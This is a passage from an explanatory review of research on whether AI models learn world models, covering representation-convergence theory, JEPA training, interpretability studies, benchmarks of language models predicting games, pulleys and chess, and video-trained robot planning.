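Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Since pictures and sentences then occur together exactly as often as the events they represent, both learners learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues mention the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which words may not capture, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys.

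The trend also depends on how one measures it. Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence with other measures in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, report that, in that study, measures of overall geometry gave the hypothesis limited support, while measures of local neighbourhoods did support it. Similarly, two maps could show the same towns near each other but arrange the continents differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds the link between performance and similarity only in the nearest-neighbour score, and adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

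Doshi and colleagues use artificial languages to explain why a sentence and its translation have similar representations inside a language model. The languages share their deeper grammatical rules but differ in the surface ones. These languages don't describe anything, so shared structure in the data can make representations similar, whether or not the data describe a world.

### A theorem, and a small model that beats large ones

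Huh and colleagues say their argument roughly agrees with the claim that scale is enough for high levels of intelligence, but they add that some methods may use scale much more efficiently than others. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that next-token prediction uses scale very inefficiently. Both work at AMI Labs, LeCun's company, so they have an interest in the answer.

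A JEPA of the kind they study gives each input a vector and learns from pairs of inputs called views. Training pulls the vectors of the two views together, while another term in the loss stops all the vectors from becoming the same. Balestriero and LeCun consider a world with finitely many states z, in which each kind of data m, such as pictures or text, shows each state in its own way, as gₘ(z). They prove that if separately trained JEPAs fₘ learn from pairs that link the same states, then

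fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z)

where h(z) is the same for every kind of data and Qₘ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). The proof is short. If every state has its own picture and its own caption, then changing from pictures to captions only relabels the states, so both networks are solving the same problem. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations, both must find it.

This proves the hypothesis for an idealised JEPA, but not for language models. The proof assumes perfect training and observations that lose no information, and Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets these conditions exactly.

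The theorem suggests that a network trained on pairs will represent what the two members of each pair share. "A dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" could be two people's descriptions of one photograph. They share the scene but not the wording, so a network that gives them similar vectors has to represent the scene. Next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a text with its own continuation. These also share an author and a style, so the network should use some of its capacity to represent those too. Balestriero and LeCun test this prediction because the theorem doesn't strictly cover next-token training. On a collection of photographs with five captions each, they estimate that the scene explained 80 per cent of the main part of the JEPA's representation, compared with 61 per cent for a network trained to predict the next token of the same captions.

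They then trained a larger text JEPA on the texts attached to 940 million web images, without showing it the images, and measured its alignment with the vision model DINOv2:

| Text model | Parameters | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

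The JEPA also scored higher on a measure of overall geometry, so this result doesn't depend on the nearest-neighbour score. The two large language models were trained on over 100 times as much text. Scale improved the language models' scores, but slowly. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.118, so a tenfold increase in parameters added about a third of a neighbour in ten.

The comparison with large models has a serious weakness, which Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Training the JEPA requires knowing which texts describe the same scene. Each image had three texts, two of which were captions written by an AI system that processes images, so the JEPA's training texts carried information from the images even though it never received a pixel. In a smaller test, replacing those captions with a paraphrase of the original text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with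 next-token prediction on the same texts is much fairer, and it supports the claim that the training method matters, not just the amount of data.

None of this makes the JEPA a better model of the world in the wider sense. The alignment score doesn't test whether a model can predict what happens next, and a model can improve its score by discarding everything that a picture doesn't show, such as the concept of freedom of speech.

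### Structure and grounding

Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh whose title includes the statement that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. A probe might recover the position of Mordor from a language model by the same method that recovers the position of Madrid. The activity could have the same structure in both cases, and the model could use it in the same way to answer questions. But the structure for Madrid came from the city's actual location, through what people wrote about it. If Madrid were 500 kilometres further north, they would have written different things, and training would have produced different activity.

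Studies of a model's internals can show that a structure exists and that the model uses it, but they can't establish grounding by themselves, because grounding also requires a history connecting the structure to the thing it represents. Cities and colours have such a history, through the people who wrote the training text. Together with the interventions, this history makes a fairly good case that some internal states of language models are about real places, in the modest sense in which a gauge is about a tank.

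A sceptic can object that the relations between words don't determine what the words refer to. If every colour word were assigned to the opposite point on the colour wheel, for example, the distances between the words would stay the same. But the colour wheel is unusually symmetrical, and most of the world isn't. Balestriero and LeCun tested whether structure is enough using a method by Schnaus and colleagues, which receives a set of pictures and a set of captions of other pictures, with no indication of which go together. The method looks for the rotation that best aligns the vectors for the pictures with the vectors for the captions. They then used that rotation to sort new pictures into ten categories by finding the nearest category name. The answers were right 83 per cent of the time with the language model Qwen3-8B and 86 per cent with their own JEPA, against 10 per cent by chance.

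The task was easier because the pictures and captions came from the same collection, so the same kinds of scene occurred about equally often in both. The small next-token model trained on the same texts as the JEPA failed in half its runs. Still, Qwen3-8B's success is good evidence against the idea that what a language model learns from text could just as well be about anything.

This doesn't give the model sight, and it would still need some input from the world to match its internal structure to real things. Huh and colleagues compare this to a question William Molyneux asked in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Children who have gained sight this way can't do it at once, but they learn quickly. If language models are similar, text gives them much of the structure, and a little contact with the world could connect it to the things it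 describes.

### The same output from a tangled network

A network can have good structure in one place without being well organised throughout. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each produce a single image, such as a skull, by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Ordinary training produced another with the same output.

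Because the input is only a position, the researchers could draw what every neuron does across the whole image. The Picbreeder network nearly had one mechanism for each regularity in the picture. The trained network handled one concept with several disconnected pieces, and these pieces interfered with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation and compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code. Varying a single weight changed one underlying concept at a time far more reliably in the Picbreeder networks than in the trained ones.

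Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but they don't demonstrate it in those models. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing from a reusable representation of symmetry, but a language model gains a lot from a single representation of Texas that it can use to answer thousands of questions about states. Still, Othello-GPT seems to have learned separate versions of one rule for different parts of the board, and Claude had a shortcut to Austin as well as the two-step path. Kumar and colleagues expect the problem to do the most damage where training data are sparse, especially at the edge of human knowledge. Language models have since proved long-open conjectures, which is evidence against a strong form of this prediction, at least in mathematics.

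Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most single neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the famous examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things misled the field. One such neuron, in an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neuron in that network's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design. If he is right, researchers could study models directly, without a replacement model like the one in the Dallas study. But this doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues, because understandable neurons can still duplicate each other's work, just as a program with readable lines can contain the same function 20 times.

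Finding out how common such duplication is would require a nearly complete account of a large model, and the teams best placed to produce one have turned to other work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

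Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of safety work, since Anthropic has to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change of plan therefore doesn't show that models lack an orderly internal structure, though it does mean that the evidence will probably keep coming from individual mechanisms that somebody thought to look for. When methods explain only some prompts, finding a mechanism is informative, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

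## Tests of how well language models predict events and the effects of actions

Anyone can test the predictions of a commercial model such as Claude, although only its developer can look inside it. The tester describes a situation and an action, asks what will happen, and compares the answer with what does happen. This directly tests a world model in the sense of a rule for how states change. The scores should be compared with a baseline, because a forecaster who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will match today's will often be right.

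### Simulating a household, a laboratory and a shop

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could replace the program that runs a text game. When a player types "open drawer 2", for example, the program describes what is in the drawer and records that it is now open. The model received the starting description, every action and reply so far, and the player's next action. It had to predict the program's next reply and whether the player had completed the task. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

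| | Household | Science lab | Text adventure | Online shop | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment | 99.9% | 98.6% | 71% | 79% | 49% |

The small Qwen model in the last row had trained on at least 40,000 recorded interactions with each environment. In the household and the laboratory, it also received the complete starting state, including things hidden from the player, such as the contents of closed drawers. Its nearly perfect scores there show that it could keep track of changes, but they don't show whether it could guess what was hidden.

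Small errors could still add up over a whole game. To check this, Li, Wang and colleagues let seven language models play inside Qwen's simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real game. In the household, the models completed 62 per cent of tasks when they played the real game, and 59 per cent when they replayed actions chosen in the simulation. In the shop, success fell from 30 to 20 per cent, mainly because the simulator couldn't predict what a search of the real shop would return. When GPT-4o's sessions began with real search results, nearly all of the loss disappeared. The simulator could apparently predict how shopping works but lacked information about the shop's stock, which it couldn't have worked out by reasoning.

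The simulators were trained on games played by GPT-4o and worked poorly for weaker players because those players took actions GPT-4o rarely took. Training on games by four different models helped, much as training on random wandering had helped in the taxi-route study.

A simulator can help an agent when a mistake is permanent. In the shop, a purchase ends the task. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents use the simulator to check whether a purchase would succeed, and keep shopping if it predicted failure. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29 to 35 per cent. GPT-4-turbo improved from 18 to 33 per cent with two checks, but reached only 26 per cent with 50. The published version, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), also reports a 15 per cent gain in the science environment when an agent learned to predict the environment before reinforcement learning.

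Average accuracy may be a poor guide to whether a simulator is useful. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested language models as simulators in 31 environments and found that success depended mostly on a few key steps, while the total number of steps only weakly predicted difficulty.

### Forecasting a game and changing it

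*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting separately from predicting the effects of actions. It used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade, do research and fight. The researchers could edit a saved game, for example by adding money to a treasury, and run it with and without the edit. Eleven language models read reports on the game so far. They forecast quantities such as military strength, inferred hidden facts such as which civilisation was most aggressive, and predicted what each edit would change.

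The score for the size of an effect compares the predicted change d̂ with the real change d:

capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

Suppose an edit raises a civilisation's score by 10 points. A model's capture is 1 if it predicts a rise of 10 and 0 if it predicts no change. If it predicts a rise of 25, its capture is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5, even though it predicted the direction correctly.

| | Quantity forecasts | Hidden traits | Size of effect (capture) | Direction of effect |
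|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

A score of zero means the model did no better than extending the current trend (for quantities), guessing (for traits and direction) or predicting no change (for the size of an effect). The ceiling is the estimated score of a predictor that knows the game's full state and rules but not its future random events.

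All eleven models had a negative capture in this setting, so they would have done better by predicting that the edits changed nothing. The main cause was over-reaction. The models changed their forecasts about as much for real edits as for placebo edits, which the researchers had chosen to have almost no effect.

Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that skill at forecasting does not reliably carry over to predicting the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3, for example, was the best at forecasting quantities but poor at predicting even the direction of an effect. The evidence for their conclusion is weaker for the size of effects than for the direction. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation with quantity forecasting is only about 0.27 for direction but about 0.75 for capture. Better forecasters tended to misjudge the size of effects less, although they still misjudged it badly.

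GPT-5.6 Sol went from −0.60 to 0.13 on capture when it was given a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. This suggests that part of the problem was ignorance of this particular game. The researchers had also modified Freeciv to give personality traits more influence on play, so what a model had read about the standard game could have misled it. But the model received tools along with the manual, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of being able to calculate.

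In a small follow-up in 36 worlds, four models advised another agent on its plans. Advice from Sol and Opus raised the agent's score by 1.4 and 1.3 points compared with letting it review its own plans. Advice from Kimi K3, a better forecaster than either, lowered it by 0.7. In one case Opus noticed that the agent had misread a conditional probability of losing as a certainty, and told it to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. Good advice in that case required predicting what would happen under each plan, which a forecast of the trend wouldn't have shown.

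### Keeping a world running

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model simulate the world of a story. The model receives the story in instalments and records each event as changes to a set of places, people and objects. In one scene, a courier carries a card to the east gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The guard can't do this unless the courier hands over the card, so the model has to include the handover even if the story leaves it out.

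The best of the eight models, Qwen-3.8-Max, completed 81 per cent of the required events and other items, and satisfied 74 per cent of the requirements about causes, order and timing. The others completed 69 to 75 per cent and satisfied 51 to 63 per cent. A model could therefore open the gate without the right events leading up to it. When the models had to create the objects and rules themselves, the average pass rate for causal requirements fell from 68 to 36 per cent. A language model judged whether each event had taken place, so these figures include its mistakes.

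In the other half of the benchmark, the models predicted how a world with fixed rules would change. Scores ran from 0 to 1. A prediction had to give the exact new value, and models lost points for missing changes or inventing them. Given the full rules, five of the eight models scored between 0.56 and 0.72. Given only a general description of the rules, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15.

Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models rely on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the world works. That seems unfair, because nobody can work out exactly how much oil will be left in a lamp if the description doesn't say how fast it burns. The models did much better at predicting which rules would take effect, scoring 0.28 to 0.50 without the details.

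The results with full rules are better evidence of a weakness, because the models had the information they needed. Their average score still fell from 0.68 at the start of the predicted period to 0.44 at the end. In a separate test, feedback after every step nearly stopped the decline. These results may understate what the best systems can do, since four of the eight models were cheaper "Flash" models and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude.

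### When causal knowledge helps an agent

An agent can have accurate information about causes and still often fail at its tasks. Song and Cai, who proved that learning from observation alone can leave a permanent error in predictions about actions, also compared agents with different kinds of world model on 134 household tasks. An agent with no world model succeeded 42 per cent of the time. Giving the agent predictions based on past sequences of events lowered its success rate to 37 per cent, or six fewer tasks, and giving it the true causal structure of the environment raised the rate only to 43 per cent.

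Song and Cai's own system reached 50 per cent. Before each action, it checks whether the prerequisites are met and predicts the effects. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the result. In retail customer service, the system succeeded 55 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent with the true causal structure and 33 per cent with predictions from past sequences. They warn against treating these figures as precise rankings. Still, the household results suggest that an agent benefits from causal knowledge mainly when something makes it apply that knowledge to its next action.

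### Pulleys

Psychologists have long used pulleys to study how people imagine machines working. Robertson and Wolff (2025) adapted the method for language models in *LLM world models are mental*. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 4, someone can lift 100 kilograms with the force normally needed for 25.

The models received each diagram as drawing code, with coordinates for the ropes, pulleys and weight. They had to work out from the coordinates which parts were connected. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 systems, where the right answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5. They were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and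 mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. They seem to have been counting pulleys, a reasonable rule of thumb but one that often gives the wrong answer.

The second experiment asked which of two systems had the greater advantage. One item can be worked through as follows:

1. Each side of the diagram has three pulleys, a weight and a person, so counting pulleys gives a tie.
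2. On the left, the parts are scattered at random. Pulling the rope does nothing to the weight, so there is no mechanical advantage.
3. On the right, the rope runs through the pulleys to the weight, so pulling it lifts the weight.
4. The right-hand system therefore has the greater advantage.

GPT-4 chose the right-hand system, but its explanation was that this system had "more pulleys and a longer path for the rope". Both systems have three pulleys, and rope length makes no difference in an ideal system. Across all items, the models chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

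An earlier version of the study, *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), included only these two experiments. It concluded that the models may contain world models that influence their answers even when their explanations are wrong. The later version added a third experiment, in which the useless system was also neatly connected but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus fell to 51 per cent. The models had probably succeeded earlier by detecting that one diagram was jumbled.

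These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't apply to current models. Robertson and Wolff also didn't test how well people do with only the code. The useful part of the study is its method of removing one misleading cue at a time until the answer depended on how the machine worked.

### Illegal moves in chess

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) that language models have no world models. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. Every ordinary chess program has one, because it stores the position of each piece and updates it after every move.

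Marcus chose chess because language models' training text almost certainly contains the rules and huge numbers of games. A model can get through the opening by imitation, since players often repeat the same openings. By the middle of a game there are too many possible positions for imitation to work, and models often start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then moved a queen over a knight in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its own king from the opposing queen. Marcus also beat Grok 3 at noughts and crosses played with y and z instead of X and O, and Grok didn't recognise that he had won.

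The queen example is strong evidence that a model can state a rule without reliably applying it, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of the board. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks made illegal moves even when a probe could read from them a position in which those moves were illegal. Marcus also wrote that he knew of no case where researchers had systematically recovered a world model from a network for a game more complicated than Othello, but Adam Karvonen had reported one for chess the year before.

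Language models still had trouble with chess in mid-2026. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a post on a York University website, introduces a benchmark by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield and puts the models barely at the level of a novice. In *ChessBench* (2026), Claude's summary of the results, Claude Opus makes legal moves only 8 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent when given a list of the legal moves. The summary concludes that the model's main failure is that it doesn't keep track of the board.

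The improvement suggests that working out the legal moves is a large part of the difficulty. But a program that ignored the board could score 100 per cent by copying any move from the list, so something other than working out the legal moves must explain the remaining 27 per cent of failures. The cause is perhaps the way the model writes its answers, and it may also explain some of the failures without the list. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the newest models still make illegal moves. But those models have done very well on games without being told the rules.

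### Working out an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The test came out in March 2026, and a blog post by ddxgz recorded scores that spring of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports much higher scores in the results that the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent on that setup, and 100 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

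Between requests, the official ARC-AGI-3 setup preserves only the notes a model writes for itself, while the alternative also preserves its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

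The newer models also learn the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. This is relevant to whether scaling alone is sufficient, because it shows that a language model with fixed weights can learn a new environment from very little experience. But the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world.

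Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where things were, what the rules seemed to be and what it planned to do. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. When Astra could also run code, it wrote several programs for a maze game with guards, including one that found routes, one that handled combat, one that predicted the guards' patrols and one that compared predictions with what happened.

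These notes and programs fit Marcus's definition of a world model quite well, except that they are outside the network. Marcus seems right that explicit models are valuable, but a language model can now build one for a game it has never seen. Other teams have built systems around this ability. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that test hypotheses with short bursts of actions and save both confirmed and rejected hypotheses in files. The agents scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model and a single graphics card. Tycho, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, solved all the public demonstration games. It plans with a runnable model of the game, which it first tries to prove wrong.

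### Right answers without a model, wrong answers with one

A model can give a right answer because it has seen the question before. To avoid this, Robertson and Wolff keep their diagrams private, and Li, Yu and colleagues generate new Freeciv worlds. Even on a new question, a model can be right by luck or through errors that cancel out. When Li, Yu and colleagues asked models to predict intermediate states as well as final ones, 5 to 10 per cent of the predictions beat the baseline on the final state but not on the intermediate ones.

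Tools make it harder to tell where a prediction comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the effects of Freeciv edits best when it wrote a simulator and ran it 50 times. This is a success for the AI system as a whole, but it is indirect evidence about what is inside the network. The program did the calculation, though the network had to contain enough information to write the program.

Failures are ambiguous too, because scores can depend heavily on how the tester presents the task as well as on the model's ability. Giving GPT-5 three examples raised its accuracy in the simulated science laboratory from 13 to 49 per cent. The examples can't have taught it much science, so they probably showed it what form its replies should take. Song and Cai raised one agent's success rate from 45 to 75 per cent by highlighting its current goal, without changing its causal information. The most extreme case is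 GPT-6 Astra on a low reasoning setting, which scored 17.5 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard setup and 98 per cent when it could keep its reasoning.

People with good world models also make mistakes. The official laws of chess include penalties for illegal moves because players sometimes make them, even with the board in front of them. An experienced driver may brake too hard on ice despite knowing that it is slippery.

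Comparing matched cases is more informative than counting errors. If a model understands a pulley system, it should give the same answer when the two diagrams swap sides and a different one when the rope comes off the weight. GPT-4o scored 55 per cent in the third pulley experiment, slightly better than chance, but doing well on a pair in one order didn't make it more likely to do well on that pair in the other order. A person who understood only some of the machines would have got the same pairs right in both orders.

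## Systems that learn from video, robots and their own experience

When a language model fails a test about pulleys or chess, that doesn't show that training on text was the cause. The evidence would be better if a system that had learned in some other way succeeded at the same kind of task. Yann LeCun's alternative is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which in its best-known versions learns from video. David Silver and Richard Sutton want systems to learn from the results of their own actions, with little or no human text.

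### How a JEPA learns

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from Meta, where LeCun then worked. It learns from video clips with pieces blanked out.

1. A network called the encoder turns the visible part of a clip into lists of numbers, its encoding.
2. A copy of the encoder does the same for the complete clip.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives the encoding of the visible part and the positions of the missing pieces. It predicts the encodings of those pieces.
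4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the prediction and the copy's encoding.

If x is the visible part, y the complete clip and Δ the positions of the missing pieces, the loss is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

where P is the predictor, E the encoder and E′ the copy.

The easiest way to get this loss to zero is to give every clip the same encoding, which would make the encodings useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by setting the copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's past weights, and by never adjusting the copy directly to make its encodings easier to predict.

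This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory behind it is poorly understood. The paper, which LeCun co-wrote, presents a JEPA that instead adds a penalty to the prediction error. The penalty takes a batch of encodings, projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve. Identical encodings would produce a single spike, so the penalty rules out collapse. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip. It can plan simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into place, and its prediction error rises when something physically implausible happens.

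A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list the possible next frames of a video. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible versions. A network trained to predict a single frame with the lowest average pixel error will blur the possibilities together. If a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, the network will predict a faint leaf in both places. *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), a statement from LeCun's company AMI Labs, gives unpredictability as the reason generative prediction has succeeded with language but does not work well on sensor data. A JEPA can leave the leaf out of its encoding and predict only the path of a ball rolling past it.

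The drawback is that a JEPA partly determines its own prediction target, whereas the data determine the target for a model that predicts words or pixels. A JEPA's encoder can lower its loss by leaving out anything hard to predict, which might include something important, such as which way a cyclist is about to turn. V-JEPA 2's predictor also gives a single answer, so it can't represent that the cyclist might go either way. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that predicts probabilities, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

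### Moving a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the 16,000 hours that LeCun calculates a four-year-old has been awake. So it doesn't learn from as little data as a child does either.

Watching videos doesn't teach a network what a robot's commands do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm controlled by people, including failed attempts. This predictor takes the encoding of the current camera image, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next image. The arm can then plan by search:

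1. Encode the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. Sample 800 possible actions and predict the encoding that each would lead to.
3. Keep the actions whose predicted encodings are closest to the goal's, and sample new actions near them. Do this for ten rounds.
4. Carry out the best action, take a new image and start again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements and then trained further on the same collection of arm recordings. Each figure below is an average over 20 attempts.

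| | Reach a position | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Carry cup | Carry box | Pick up and place cup | Pick up and place box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 100% | 65% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Octo | 100% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 70% | 15% | 10% |

People did some of the planning for the tasks in the last two columns. They supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place, and the program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle still showed that current models were brittle.

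The predictions were only roughly right. In one test, the correct action was to move the arm 10 centimetres to one side, but the action with the best score moved it about 5 centimetres. Because the system observes the scene again after every action, it can cover the remaining distance with the next one.

Even so, a network trained without text learned enough about the effects of its actions to pick up unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar room. That knowledge is a small grounded world model, so a system can acquire one without text. The result leaves open whether a system can also acquire one from text.

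Another test in the same paper is more relevant to the comparison. Given a video of someone cooking, the system had to guess what the person would do one second later. A prediction counted as right if the true action was among five guesses. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 per cent, while the best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6 per cent. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million parameters, scored 32.7 per cent. For anticipating movement, training on video seems to matter more than size. The two approaches can also work together. When the researchers connected their encoder to a language model, the combination had leading scores for its size on several tests of questions about videos.

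### Scaling a JEPA

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether such models improve predictably with scale, as language models do. They kept a newer Meta video encoder fixed and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The recordings included 6,692 hours of video matched with actions. The prediction error L in new scenes followed the law

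L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the amount of computation, E is the error that more computation can't remove, and the other letters are constants. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two largest models to within about 0.001.

In simulation, simpler abilities appeared first. Models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ training operations, and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They needed between 10²¹ and 10²² operations to get round an obstacle. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations could push an object towards a target.

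So scaling works outside text, but on the real robot arm it was already bringing little further improvement. With the constants that Zholus and colleagues report, the error at the largest training run is about 0.223, close to the floor E of 0.218. Ten times more computation would reduce the error by only about 2 per cent. They conclude that further progress will probably need more varied robot data, not just more parameters.

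The training method also mattered. When models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, some smaller models got around the obstacle better than larger ones. After extra training on ten-step predictions, performance again clearly improved with more computation.

The search can also be improved. V-JEPA 2 scores an action with a hand-written rule, the distance between two encodings. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a score for how likely the action is, given the goal. When shown a picture of the goal, a real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials with the new score and 60 with the distance. With the new score and typed instructions instead of a picture, it completed 94, perhaps because a picture also includes irrelevant details.

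These robot results come from Meta and universities. AMI Labs has not published a comparable system. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), investors gave the company $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old. Its researchers have published papers, including Balestriero and LeCun's study of a small text JEPA. But the company's Michael Rabbat, who also co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper, said it is in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September. AMI Labs therefore has good evidence for the early steps of its plan, but no product.

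### Why LeCun doesn't count video generators

Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a video scene that a user or an AI agent can move around in. Transformer reports that agents can stay in a scene for only a few minutes and can do little besides walk and jump.

LeCun denies that producing such video amounts to having a world model. *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, 雷峰网's Chinese report of his 2026 talk at the ECCV computer vision conference, says he called pixel prediction a false problem. A generator needs only one convincing continuation, whereas a planner must predict what would happen after each of several actions. Much of a generator's work also goes into details that don't affect the plan, such as the texture of grass.

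World Labs partly agrees. It wrote that Genie 3 and its own interactive video generator show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city can look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

Assran and colleagues tested LeCun's view in practice by comparing V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained Cosmos further on recordings of the robot arm and used it to plan by the same kind of search. In one laboratory, the arm reached the right position 80 per cent of the time with Cosmos but never picked up and placed an object. With V-JEPA 2, it placed the cup 80 per cent of the time and the box 50 per cent. The arm grasped the box 20 per cent of the time with either system.

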